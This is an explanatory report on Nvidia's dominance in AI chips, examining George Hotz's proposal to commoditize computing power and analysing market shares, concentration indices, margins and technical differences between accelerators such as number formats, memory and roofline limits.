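# Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and whether interchangeable computing power would reduce it

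## AI chips and the argument for making computing power a commodity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to multiply large matrices, or tables of numbers. Training an AI model and answering questions with it both consist mostly of this work, which an accelerator does far faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Nvidia, an American company that started out in graphics chips for video games, designs the accelerators that provide most of the world's AI computing power and earns very high margins on them. One proposed remedy for Nvidia's dominance is software that runs the same AI work on any company's chip. Computing power would then become a commodity, a good that buyers treat as interchangeable regardless of who made it, and sellers would have to compete mainly on price.

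### What an accelerator does

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with 2,048 rows and columns takes about 17 billion FLOPs, because each of the 2,048² entries in the answer needs 2,048 multiplications and nearly as many additions. Speed is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s). A teraflop machine does 10^12 a second and a petaflop machine does 10^15. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak speed of 312 teraflops for the A100, an accelerator from 2020. At that speed, the multiplication would take about 55 millionths of a second.

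A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number format for every chip. In *AI Chip Sales*, its database of shipments, Epoch AI treats operations per second as the single most useful metric for a chip but warns that real performance can diverge from it. A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to supply data quickly. When a job is spread over many chips, performance also depends on the links between them.

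Training produces a model. Thousands of chips pass data through it, measure its errors and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), repeating this for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A language model writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory for each fragment, so inference often strains the memory more than the arithmetic. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half its computing power in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

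A chip that works well for training may not work as well for inference, and its FLOP/s may not show the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports, for example, that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps on its own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

### Who designs, makes, owns and rents the chips

Nvidia and AMD, its long-standing competitor in graphics processors, sell merchant chips, meaning chips for any buyer. Google and Amazon design in-house chips, the TPU and Trainium, for their own data centres. Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. These categories overlap slightly, because Google has started to sell TPU systems too. The venture investor Tunguz quotes the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent, as saying that the first ones reached customers' own data centres in the second quarter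 of 2026.

Designing a chip and making one are separate businesses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Google designs the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Those orders go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's. TSMC also joins the processor to its memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build many of Nvidia's chips into complete machines. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

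Most of these machines go to the "hyperscalers", the few technology companies with the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and sometimes Oracle. These companies use the machines to train their own models and run products such as search and advertising, and all but Meta rent out the rest as cloud computing. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

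### Hotz's proposal of 2023

George Hotz is an American programmer known for unlocking the iPhone and breaking into the PlayStation 3. He later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, and in 2023 he started a computer company. He stated its aim on the first slide of its pitch deck, *the tiny corp*: "We will commoditize the petaflop."

He repeated it in May 2023 on the blog he writes as geohot, explaining that he feared large organisations would come to control most of the world's computing power. He estimated that the human brain has about 20 petaflops of computing power, which cost around $1 million to buy or $100 an hour to rent. A month later, in the Latent Space interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, he said that watching OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appear before Congress had persuaded him to start the company. He said he wanted to make it structurally impossible for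 governments or other large organisations to clamp down on access to AI hardware.

The deck compares one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, with ten AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming cards. The prices and specifications below are Hotz's figures for 2023. The last two rows are calculated from them by division.

| | One Nvidia A100 | Ten AMD 7900 XTX |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 312 teraflops | 1,230 teraflops |
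| Memory | 40 GB | 240 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,039 GB/s | 9,600 GB/s |
| Power | 400 W | 3,550 W |
| Price | $10,450 | $9,990 |
| Price per petaflop | about $33,500 | about $8,100 |
| Teraflops per watt | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Most of these figures are correct. AMD's *Radeon RX 7900 XTX* page lists 123 teraflops per card. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon RX 7900 Series Deep Dive* lists the same speed, along with memory bandwidth of 960 GB/s, power draw of 355 watts and a launch price of $999. Epoch AI puts a standalone A100 at around $10,000 in 2023. The one error is the 40 GB A100's memory bandwidth, which is 1,555 GB/s according to Nvidia's data sheet, not the 2,039 GB/s of the 80 GB version. The error favours Nvidia, so it doesn't help Hotz's case.

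His summary of the table is less reliable. He called the AMD cards a better buy by a factor of three or more, even after the cost of the machine and three years of running it. But ten cards draw almost nine times the power of one A100. Over three years at full load, at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, they use about $9,300 of electricity, compared with $1,050 for the A100. Counting only chips and electricity, the AMD cards' advantage per dollar falls from about fourfold to about 2.3-fold.

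That is still a big gap if the ten cards can do the work of one large chip. Each card has 24 GB of memory, so a larger model has to be split across several cards, which must then constantly pass data to one another. A100s can do this at 600 GB/s over Nvidia's dedicated links, compared with 64 GB/s over the ordinary expansion slot listed on the same data sheet. The A100 was also ageing by the time of the comparison. Nvidia had been shipping its successor, the H100, since late 2022, and two more generations have followed. Epoch AI describes the latest, Rubin, as only recently on its way to customers. The table is therefore evidence about 2023, and weak evidence of what either company's chips are worth now.

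Hotz found it interesting that so few people took the bargain. "Nobody in ML [machine learning] uses it", he wrote of the AMD card, and he blamed AMD's software, which crashed his computer and returned wrong answers. Saying nobody used it was an exaggeration even then, and it is less accurate now. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of which chips research papers cite, counts 472 citations of AMD hardware in 2026, up from 251 in 2025, though Nvidia remains far ahead.

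Hotz argued that FLOPS "aren't a commodity" because a buyer could not get the same work out of a teraflop from AMD as from one from Nvidia for the same effort. He contrasted this with the machines that mine bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. These machines repeat one calculation, the hash, so hashes per watt and hashes per dollar fully specify them.

To bring AI chips closer to that condition, he offered tinygrad, a framework (the toolkit in which developers write and run models) that breaks every model down into 12 basic operations. By his count, PyTorch, the standard framework, needed at least 250. Anyone with a new chip would need to implement only the 12. He hoped 50 companies would compete to sell computing power, with software that ran on any of their chips as easily as Linux runs with 50 makes of network card. This was still some way off in June 2023, when he estimated that tinygrad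 was about five times slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's chips.

### Five premises

Hotz never laid his reasoning out step by step. Put in order, it needs five premises.

1. Part of Nvidia's profit is rent, income above what would keep the company producing and investing, and Nvidia can collect it because buyers lack close substitutes.
2. Rival hardware can do the same work at comparable cost, where cost covers buying, housing, powering and running the chip.
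3. Software can make switching cheap, in money, engineers' time and lost performance.
4. Rivals can deliver in volume.
5. Given all this, price competition lowers the leader's margin and its share of the market.

Any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Hotz put Nvidia's margins at 80%, but not all of that is economic rent, because part of it pays for the next generation of chips and for the software that makes the current one useful. If nearly all of it were spent that way, a price war would mostly slow Nvidia's development.

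The third premise matters more to some buyers than to others. Suppose that moving a company's code to another chip costs a fixed sum S, and that the company needs Q units of computing. It gains by moving only if Nvidia's price per unit exceeds the rival's by more than S/Q. If moving costs $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion on Nvidia's chips gains from any saving above 1%, while a company that spends $20 million needs a saving of more than 50%. The largest buyers can afford to switch without a portable framework, or to design their own chips, so cheaper switching would help smaller buyers most.

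The fifth premise looks like textbook economics, but Hotz's own business plan fits poorly with it. He told investors that if developers adopted tinygrad, his company would have a "moat forever", because people will pay extra for the hardware used to develop and test the software. He may well be right, in which case software that runs everywhere still leaves room for a margin, and some of Nvidia's rent would pass to whoever writes the software instead of disappearing.

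Critics of the argument mostly dispute premises 3 and 4. The software lock-in objection is that developers have put so many years into CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its related tools that a rival chip with the same rated speed does less in practice and is harder to use. The limited supply objection is that nearly all chip designers depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so while demand exceeds what those companies can produce, even a perfect substitute for Nvidia's chips would sell out at a high price.

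### Three outcomes that people run together

Lower prices, a smaller market share for Nvidia and wider access to computing power can each happen without the others.

Computing has become much cheaper while Nvidia has led the market. Its flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but by Epoch AI's figures the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A falling price of computation therefore doesn't by itself show that competition is working. Judging that requires comparing the actual price with what Nvidia would have charged if it had faced closer substitutes, which price lists don't show.

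A fall in Nvidia's share also need not help anyone outside the largest companies. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world total at that time. Each TPU that Google installs for its own use lowers that share and adds to the largest owner's holdings, but it does not directly make chips cheaper for other buyers.

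A company can use a great deal of computing power while owning almost none. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single H100) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, on Epoch AI's median estimates, nearly all of it rented. Hotz would not have counted that as success, because he wanted people to own the machines their AI runs on. A company that rents computing power depends on the owner's willingness to renew the contract.

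So far, a greater supply of AI chips has not spread ownership of computing power more widely. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over the first two years of that growth, the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% to 71%, according to Epoch AI.

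## How concentrated chip supply is and how much of Nvidia's margin is rent

Published figures for Nvidia's share of AI chips range from 39% to about 90%, and they can all be right because they count different things. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan based the 39% figure on supply deals for the years ahead, and he estimated that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. NDTV Profit reported both figures in late 2026. The New York Times estimated that Nvidia's share of the chips in big AI projects is about 90%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* cites that estimate alongside Epoch AI's much lower estimate of Nvidia's share of computing power.

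| What the share counts | Period | Nvidia | Google | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI chips | 2023–2025 | 83% | not given | JPMorgan, in NDTV Profit |
| Computing power shipped | April–June 2026 | 62.5% | 25.4% | Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times |
| Computing power delivered since 2022 | to late 2025 | about 66% | about 18% | added up from Epoch AI |
| Future supply deals with leading AI developers | late 2026 | 39% | not given | JPMorgan, in NDTV Profit |

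### Why the shares differ

Nvidia's share of revenue is higher than its share of computing power, mainly because in-house chips are sold at a lower markup. Nvidia's revenue includes its profit on each chip, whereas the only sale recorded for a TPU that Google designs for its own data centres is Broadcom's sale to Google, at a lower markup than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, which has 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's speed and costs $37,000, according to Epoch AI. For the computing power of one H100, Google therefore pays about $5,200 and Nvidia's customers pay about $14,600. Between April and June 2026, Nvidia shipped about 2.5 times as much computing power as Google. At those prices, Nvidia's chips would have brought in seven times as much revenue as Google's.

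Nvidia's revenue share is slightly lower in the latest company accounts than in JPMorgan's figures. Hindustan Times lists $89 billion for Nvidia's data-centre business in the quarter to July 2026, $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chips in the quarter to August and $8.5 billion for AMD's data-centre business in the quarter to September. Nvidia's share of the total is 78%. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's and Broadcom's figures include networking equipment, AMD's includes ordinary server processors, and Amazon and Huawei are missing.

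Computing power is harder to count than money. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips delivered, whether or not they are running yet. Chip companies rarely publish the number delivered, so Epoch AI estimates it from revenue. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by an estimated average price. For Google, it estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue came from TPUs, then divides that by a price estimated from the cost of the parts.

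Two company disclosures provide a check on these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million. Amazon disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, while Epoch AI had first estimated 2.5 million. So the estimate of Nvidia's share is probably right to within several percentage points, but the smallest shares could be off by a large fraction of their size.

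The installed stock changes more slowly than shipments do. The table's figures are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from 2022 on, with Amazon's count lowered to match its disclosure. Google's share of new shipments in 2026 is well above its share of the installed stock, so its share of the stock is growing. Nvidia has lost some share, but it has still accounted for at least 58% of shipments in every quarter since the start of 2025.

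Nvidia had more than 80% of such deals in 2023–2025, so JPMorgan's 39% would be a steep drop. But it covers only the leading AI developers, which can most easily afford to switch because of their size, so their deals probably overstate how far other buyers will move. The deals are also promises, and Nvidia's rivals still have to get the chips made. If JPMorgan counted gigawatts or computing power instead of dollars, Nvidia's share of the money would be larger than 39%, because its chips cost more per unit of computing.

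Nvidia is not preparing for lower sales. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This increase is compatible with JPMorgan's figure, because a company can double its sales and still lose share in a market that triples.

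### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the sellers' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Epoch AI's shares for April to June 2026, which Hindustan Times gives for five designers, produce:

62.5² (Nvidia) + 25.4² (Google) + 4.6² (Amazon) + 4.1² (AMD) + 3.2² (Huawei) ≈ 4,600

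Two equal sellers would score 5,000. Nvidia alone accounts for 85% of the index, because the index squares each seller's share and so gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The index for the installed stock is about 4,700, so Google's growth has barely changed it.

The December 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 edition. The AI chip market is far above both thresholds. American authorities use the index mainly to decide which mergers to examine more closely, and a high score isn't illegal in itself.

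Errors in the shares don't change that conclusion. One research firm estimated the price of a TPU v7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI estimated $12,000. If Google paid a third less for all its TPUs, the same spending would have bought 50% more of them. Nvidia's share would then be about 55% and the index about 4,300.

The choice of chips to count matters much more. Someone who wants chips for their own building can't buy a Trainium, and Google has only just begun to sell TPU systems. Huawei is barely an option outside China. The index below is recalculated for each of these narrower markets from the same quarterly shares.

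| Chips counted | Nvidia's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All five designers | 62.5% | 4,600 |
| Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and all of Google's TPUs | 66% | 5,050 |
| Merchant chips only (Nvidia, AMD, Huawei) | 90% | 8,070 |
| Nvidia and AMD only | 94% | 8,840 |

A company that rents computing power has more choice than the bottom rows suggest, since Google and Amazon both rent out their own chips. But it has slightly less choice than the first row suggests, because Google keeps some of its TPUs for its own products. Most buyers have an amount of choice somewhere between the first row and the last.

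To decide which products belong in a market, competition authorities ask whether a single seller of all of them could profitably raise the price by a small amount, typically 5%. If enough buyers would switch to some other product, that product belongs in the market too. For AI chips, the answer depends on the cost of moving software. If a company's code runs well only on Nvidia's chips, a 5% price rise won't make it leave, and for that company the market contains one seller and the index is 10,000. Premise 1 therefore can't be settled separately from premise 3, because the ease of switching determines which chipmakers count as Nvidia's rivals.

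### What a 75% margin means

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%, so its prices are far above that cost. A concentrated market doesn't guarantee such margins, because even two sellers of identical goods can undercut each other until the price is close to cost if both have spare capacity.

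A product with gross margin m sells for 1/(1 − m) times its cost. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so it charges almost four times what its products cost it. It expects a margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), which would lower the ratio to about 3.5.

The margin on the chip itself appears to be higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one B200:

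| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Chips lost to faults in packaging | $1,000 |
| The processor itself (two pieces of silicon) | $900 |
| Power supply parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |

The last row is the total minus the other four. Packaging losses are the least certain item, ranging from $420 to $1,700. When packaging fails, the processor and memory inside the package are lost as well. Epoch AI calculates much of the rest by simple multiplication. For example, it multiplies 192 GB of memory by about $15 per gigabyte, and it assumes a price of $17,000 per silicon wafer.

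At reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000, a B200 sells for roughly five to six times its production cost, a margin of around 80%. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, probably because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems whose other parts have lower margins. The price is less certain than the cost because Huang gave that range in March 2024, before the chip went on sale. If the true price were nearer $26,000, the margin would be 75%.

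Economists use the Lerner index to measure a seller's power over price. It is

L = (P − MC) / P

where P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more unit. L is zero when the price equals marginal cost and approaches one as the markup grows. If $6,400 is about what one more B200 costs, L is around 0.8. Gross margin is a common stand-in for the index, but an imperfect one, because the accounts average over many products and include some costs that don't rise with each extra chip.

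Even an exact Lerner index wouldn't measure rent, because it leaves out research and software costs. Epoch AI's cost estimate is right to exclude them for the index, since designing a chip costs the same whether Nvidia sells one or a million. But a measure of rent has to count them, because a company that never recovered its research costs would stop doing research.

### Three kinds of income inside the margin

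Monopoly rent is the income a seller earns because buyers lack close substitutes. Hotz's argument is about this income, which interchangeable chips would reduce.

Scarcity rent, by contrast, arises when factories can't make enough of a good and buyers bid up its price until demand matches what is available. Every seller earns this rent, even in a fully competitive market, until capacity catches up. AI chips are susceptible to it because their designers all need the same few inputs. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025.

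The return on past research repays what Nvidia spent years ago on designs and software, and economists call it a quasi-rent. The part needed to make the next round of research worth funding isn't rent in the sense of premise 1.

A short formula separates monopoly rent from scarcity rent. Let ε be the percentage fall in a seller's unit sales when it raises its price by 1%. A seller that maximises profit and can make as many units as it likes sets its price so that L = 1/ε. With a limit on output, the condition becomes

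L = 1/ε + λ/P

where λ is the extra profit the seller would make if it could produce one more unit. The first term reflects the lack of substitutes, and the second reflects scarcity. Suppose L is 0.75. If ε is 4, substitutes are fairly good, and scarcity explains 0.50 of the 0.75. If ε is 1.33, scarcity explains none of it.

The formula also shows why better substitutes might not lower prices during a shortage. Suppose new software makes rival chips easier to use and raises ε from 2 to 4, but no company can increase its output. The same buyers still get the same number of chips and pay the same price. The first term falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the second rises from 0.25 to 0.50, so Nvidia's margin doesn't change until someone makes more chips.

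Outsiders can't work out ε or λ from Nvidia's accounts, so they can't split its margin precisely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100-generation chips sold for an average of about $30,700 in 2023, when there was reportedly a shortage, and $25,600 in 2025. That 17% fall is small next to a fourfold markup, which suggests that most of the margin didn't depend on that particular shortage. This is weak evidence because newer chips were pulling the price down by 2025, while the average had come to include the H200, a more expensive version with more memory.

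Some scarcity rent also goes to Nvidia's suppliers, and Nvidia records it as a cost. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share rose partly because newer chips carry more memory. Rising memory prices could explain the lower margin that Nvidia forecasts, but discounts or the cost of launching a new generation of chips could explain it equally well.

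### How much research the margin has to pay for

The return on research is easier to put a limit on. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had about $86.6 billion of gross profit and $9.2 billion of operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration. Research spending was therefore less than 11% of gross profit. The remaining $77.5 billion was operating income, equal to 67% of revenue.

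This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because research is risky and investors need large profits from the successes to make up for the failures. But the gap is large enough to cover many failures. If a company spent $9.2 billion on a project that would bring in $86.6 billion if it worked, it would break even at odds of about one in nine. Those odds may be reasonable for a new chip company, but they are far too pessimistic for the next product of a company that already leads the market and has customers waiting. Nvidia also spent less when it was developing the chips it sells now. Its operating expenses were $5.8 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

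Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. Broadcom has less power to set prices than Nvidia because its customer, Google, is very large and designs the TPU's architecture itself. If Nvidia had sold the same goods in its latest quarter at a 60% gross margin, its revenue would have been $73 billion instead of $115.8 billion, a price cut of 37%. It would still have had about $35 billion left after operating expenses.

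Broadcom's margin is an imperfect benchmark for a competitive one, because it may also include rent and Broadcom doesn't have to fund a software platform like CUDA. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia would sell the same number of chips at the lower price. But by this calculation, Nvidia could cut prices by more than a third and still cover its whole research budget, so a price war wouldn't mostly come out of research spending.

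Nvidia's use of its cash also suggests that it doesn't need a 75% margin to keep going. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, about three times its operating expenses. Over the previous three quarters, it also spent 58% of its operating cash flow on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, according to JPMorgan figures reported by NDTV Profit. Shareholders do need some return to keep their money in the company, and some of those investments may support future production.

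There is therefore good evidence for the first half of premise 1, that a large part of Nvidia's profit is more than it needs to keep producing and investing. The second half, that Nvidia earns this excess because buyers lack close substitutes, is probably true of much of the excess. How much is uncertain, because Nvidia's profits have grown fastest in years when chips were scarce, and that scarcity may explain some of the excess.

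### Concentration among the owners of chips

Buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI attributes 71% of AI computing power to the five largest hyperscalers, but because five companies share it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is much lower for buyers than for chip designers. If the five held equal amounts, they would contribute only about 1,000 points to the index.

Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. Adding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and dividing AMD's chips between Meta and Microsoft, gives Google roughly 24% of the total, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. These five shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 1,100 and 1,200, and the other owners add a little more. That is below the American guidelines' threshold for high concentration and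 about a quarter of the score for chip design. The estimate leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's.

Large buyers pay lower prices than the average customer, so Nvidia earns its highest margins on smaller ones, whose purchases are now growing faster. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's "hyperscale" customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, or 56%, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales to this group had grown 71% in a year, while sales to AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses had grown 195%. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscale share was about 69% a year earlier.

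Nvidia's older disclosures put its five biggest customers at only slightly over 50% in the quarter to January 2026, so the "hyperscale" category probably includes more than the five companies above. The trend is clearer than the exact share. Epoch AI's ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and ownership of Nvidia's chips may have become less concentrated since then. The five companies' combined share would fall only if that change outweighed the growing number of TPUs in Google's data centres.

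## When calculations on different chips are interchangeable

Premise 2 of the commodity argument is that rival hardware can do the same work as Nvidia's at comparable cost. Any accelerator can multiply two matrices, but it would often be a mistake to treat a chip with twice the rated FLOP/s as worth two of the slower one. Chips with equal ratings can differ in their number formats, their memory and the links between them, and they reach different fractions of their rated speeds.

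### Number formats

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers but round more coarsely. The 4-bit format on the newest chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, software groups the numbers into blocks and stores a scale factor for each block, and the chip multiplies every number in the block by that factor.

AMD and Nvidia define these blocks differently. AMD adopted MXFP4, an open standard in which 32 numbers share a scale factor that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale factor. This factor is an 8-bit floating-point number, so it can also take values between powers of two. A second factor, with 32 bits, applies to the whole table of numbers.

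Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. Whichever power of two MXFP4 uses as its scale factor, the nearest values it can store are 6 and 8, so the error is 1. NVFP4 can use a scale factor of 1.125 and store 6 × 1.125 = 6.75, so the error is 0.25. NVFP4 takes slightly more memory, at about 4.5 bits per number, including the scale factors, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes NVFP4 as fast becoming the default for 4-bit versions of models.

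AMD's MI355X does 4-bit arithmetic only in MXFP4. To run an NVFP4 model on it, a company has to either convert the model to MXFP4 and check that its answers are still good, or run it in a longer format at lower speed. AMD's newer MI455X handles both formats. Google's TPU v7, called Ironwood, has no 4-bit arithmetic.

### Memory and the links between chips

Researchers at Harvard and Meta found that memory size can matter as much as speed. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerators, most of them at least a generation old. One of them, a Groq chip designed for inference, reads its memory at 80 TB/s, 24 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, but holds only 0.23 GB, compared with the H100's 80 GB. Depending on the platform, between 2 and 576 accelerators were needed to run Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

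Golden and colleagues modelled how quickly and efficiently each platform would generate text. Groq was in the leading group only when they ignored the time that chips spend waiting for data from one another.

Fast links have become more valuable because many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word-fragment, or token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If an operator spreads them over 64 chips instead of 8, each chip holds 4 instead of 32 and has more memory left for users' requests. In tests of its own GB200 system with a related model, Nvidia reported that spreading the experts more widely produced up to 2.28 times as much output per chip.

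The operator needs fast links among all those chips to get this benefit. Nvidia connects 72 in a rack, while AMD connected only 8 directly until the MI455X, which also comes in racks of 72. Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood chips, although Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) note in *TPUv7* that Google supported groups of no more than 2,048 in late 2025. Nine separate AMD servers with eight chips each may have the same total FLOP/s as one 72-chip rack and still be much worse at serving a large mixture-of-experts model.

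### Advertised and achieved speed

Chips also fall short of their rated peak speeds by different amounts. Patel and colleagues report that in SemiAnalysis's tests, which used matrix multiplications chosen to give the highest possible speed, Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) reached about 80% of its rated peak. The next generation, Blackwell, reached a percentage in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series reached only the 50s to 60s.

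Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because of power limits. A chipmaker calculates the peak by multiplying the operations per clock cycle by the highest clock speed the chip can reach, even briefly. Under a heavy load, the chip slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. Some benchmarks hide this slowdown by multiplying tables full of zeros, which draws less power because fewer transistors switch.

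The gap can cancel out an advantage on paper. AMD's MI300 is rated at 2,614 teraflops for 8-bit arithmetic, 32% more than the H100's 1,979. If the MI300 reaches 60% of its rating and the H100 reaches 80%, they achieve nearly the same speed, 1,568 and 1,583 teraflops. This assumes that the measured percentages apply to 8-bit arithmetic.

Real workloads run slower still, because chips wait for memory and for one another. Patel and colleagues give 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's chips. Software accounts for much of the remaining gap.

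### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate whether arithmetic or memory will limit a chip:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a chip does for each byte it reads from memory. When this number is low, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, so a higher peak speed doesn't help.

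AMD's MI455X is rated at 20 petaflops for 8-bit calculations and has a memory bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, according to Shan and colleagues. Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 petaflops and 22 TB/s. At 100 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits the MI455X to 2.33 petaflops (23.3 trillion bytes per second × 100).

| Operations per byte | MI455X | Rubin | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 petaflops | 2.20 petaflops | 6% |
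| 500 | 11.65 petaflops | 11.00 petaflops | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20.00 petaflops | 17.50 petaflops | 14% |

AMD's 14% lead on paper appears only when arithmetic limits speed, which happens above about 795 operations per byte on Rubin and about 858 on the MI455X. Below both thresholds, memory bandwidth is the limit, so AMD's lead is only 6% and both chips run below their rated speeds. At 100 operations per byte, they run at about an eighth of those speeds.

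The number of users determines which row applies. When a language model generates text with 8-bit parameters, each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. Serving 50 users at once gives about 100 operations per byte, and the MI455X would need about 430 users to reach its peak. When the model reads a prompt, arithmetic is usually the limit because the chip can process thousands of tokens together. These simplified figures ignore the separate memory that each user's conversation takes up, and the fact that in a mixture of experts, only some users share each expert's parameters.

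The best chip therefore depends on the workload. When Golden and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 70B, Cerebras's chip, which is made from an entire silicon wafer, had the best combination of speed and energy use for small numbers of simultaneous requests. As that number grew, the H100, the MI300, Google's TPU and the SambaNova accelerator became competitive. When the researchers ran a smaller model on real hardware, Cerebras's chip took 23% as long per token as the H100.

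The roofline leaves out memory size, where AMD has a much bigger lead. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory and Nvidia's Rubin has 288 GB. If a model's parameters take up 200 GB, the MI455X has 232 GB left for users' conversations and Rubin has 88 GB. An operator limited by that space could serve 2.6 times as many users at once on the MI455X, a much bigger advantage than a 6% difference in bandwidth. A small model that serves few users would gain almost nothing from the extra memory.

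The calculation also assumes that the chips perform as their makers rate them. If the MI455X reached 60% of its peak and Rubin reached 75%, roughly as their predecessors did, Rubin would be ahead at 1,000 operations per byte, with 13.1 petaflops to AMD's 12. The product name may not identify the chip precisely either, because most of the MI455 chips that Meta has ordered are a special version with half the processor silicon and half as many memory stacks.

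### Cost per token at a stated speed

Someone who runs a chatbot wants answers of a certain quality, delivered quickly enough, at the lowest cost. A better unit than FLOP/s is therefore the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

A chip that costs $1 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second costs about $0.056 per million tokens. This figure already reflects memory, links and clock speed, because the token rate is measured on a complete system.

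The unit has to specify response speed. An operator can make tokens cheaper by serving more users at once, but each user then gets an answer more slowly. A chip that is cheapest at 20 tokens per second per user may not be cheapest at 100. The unit also has to specify the model and number format, because changing either can make the answers less accurate and therefore not interchangeable.

### Google's Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell

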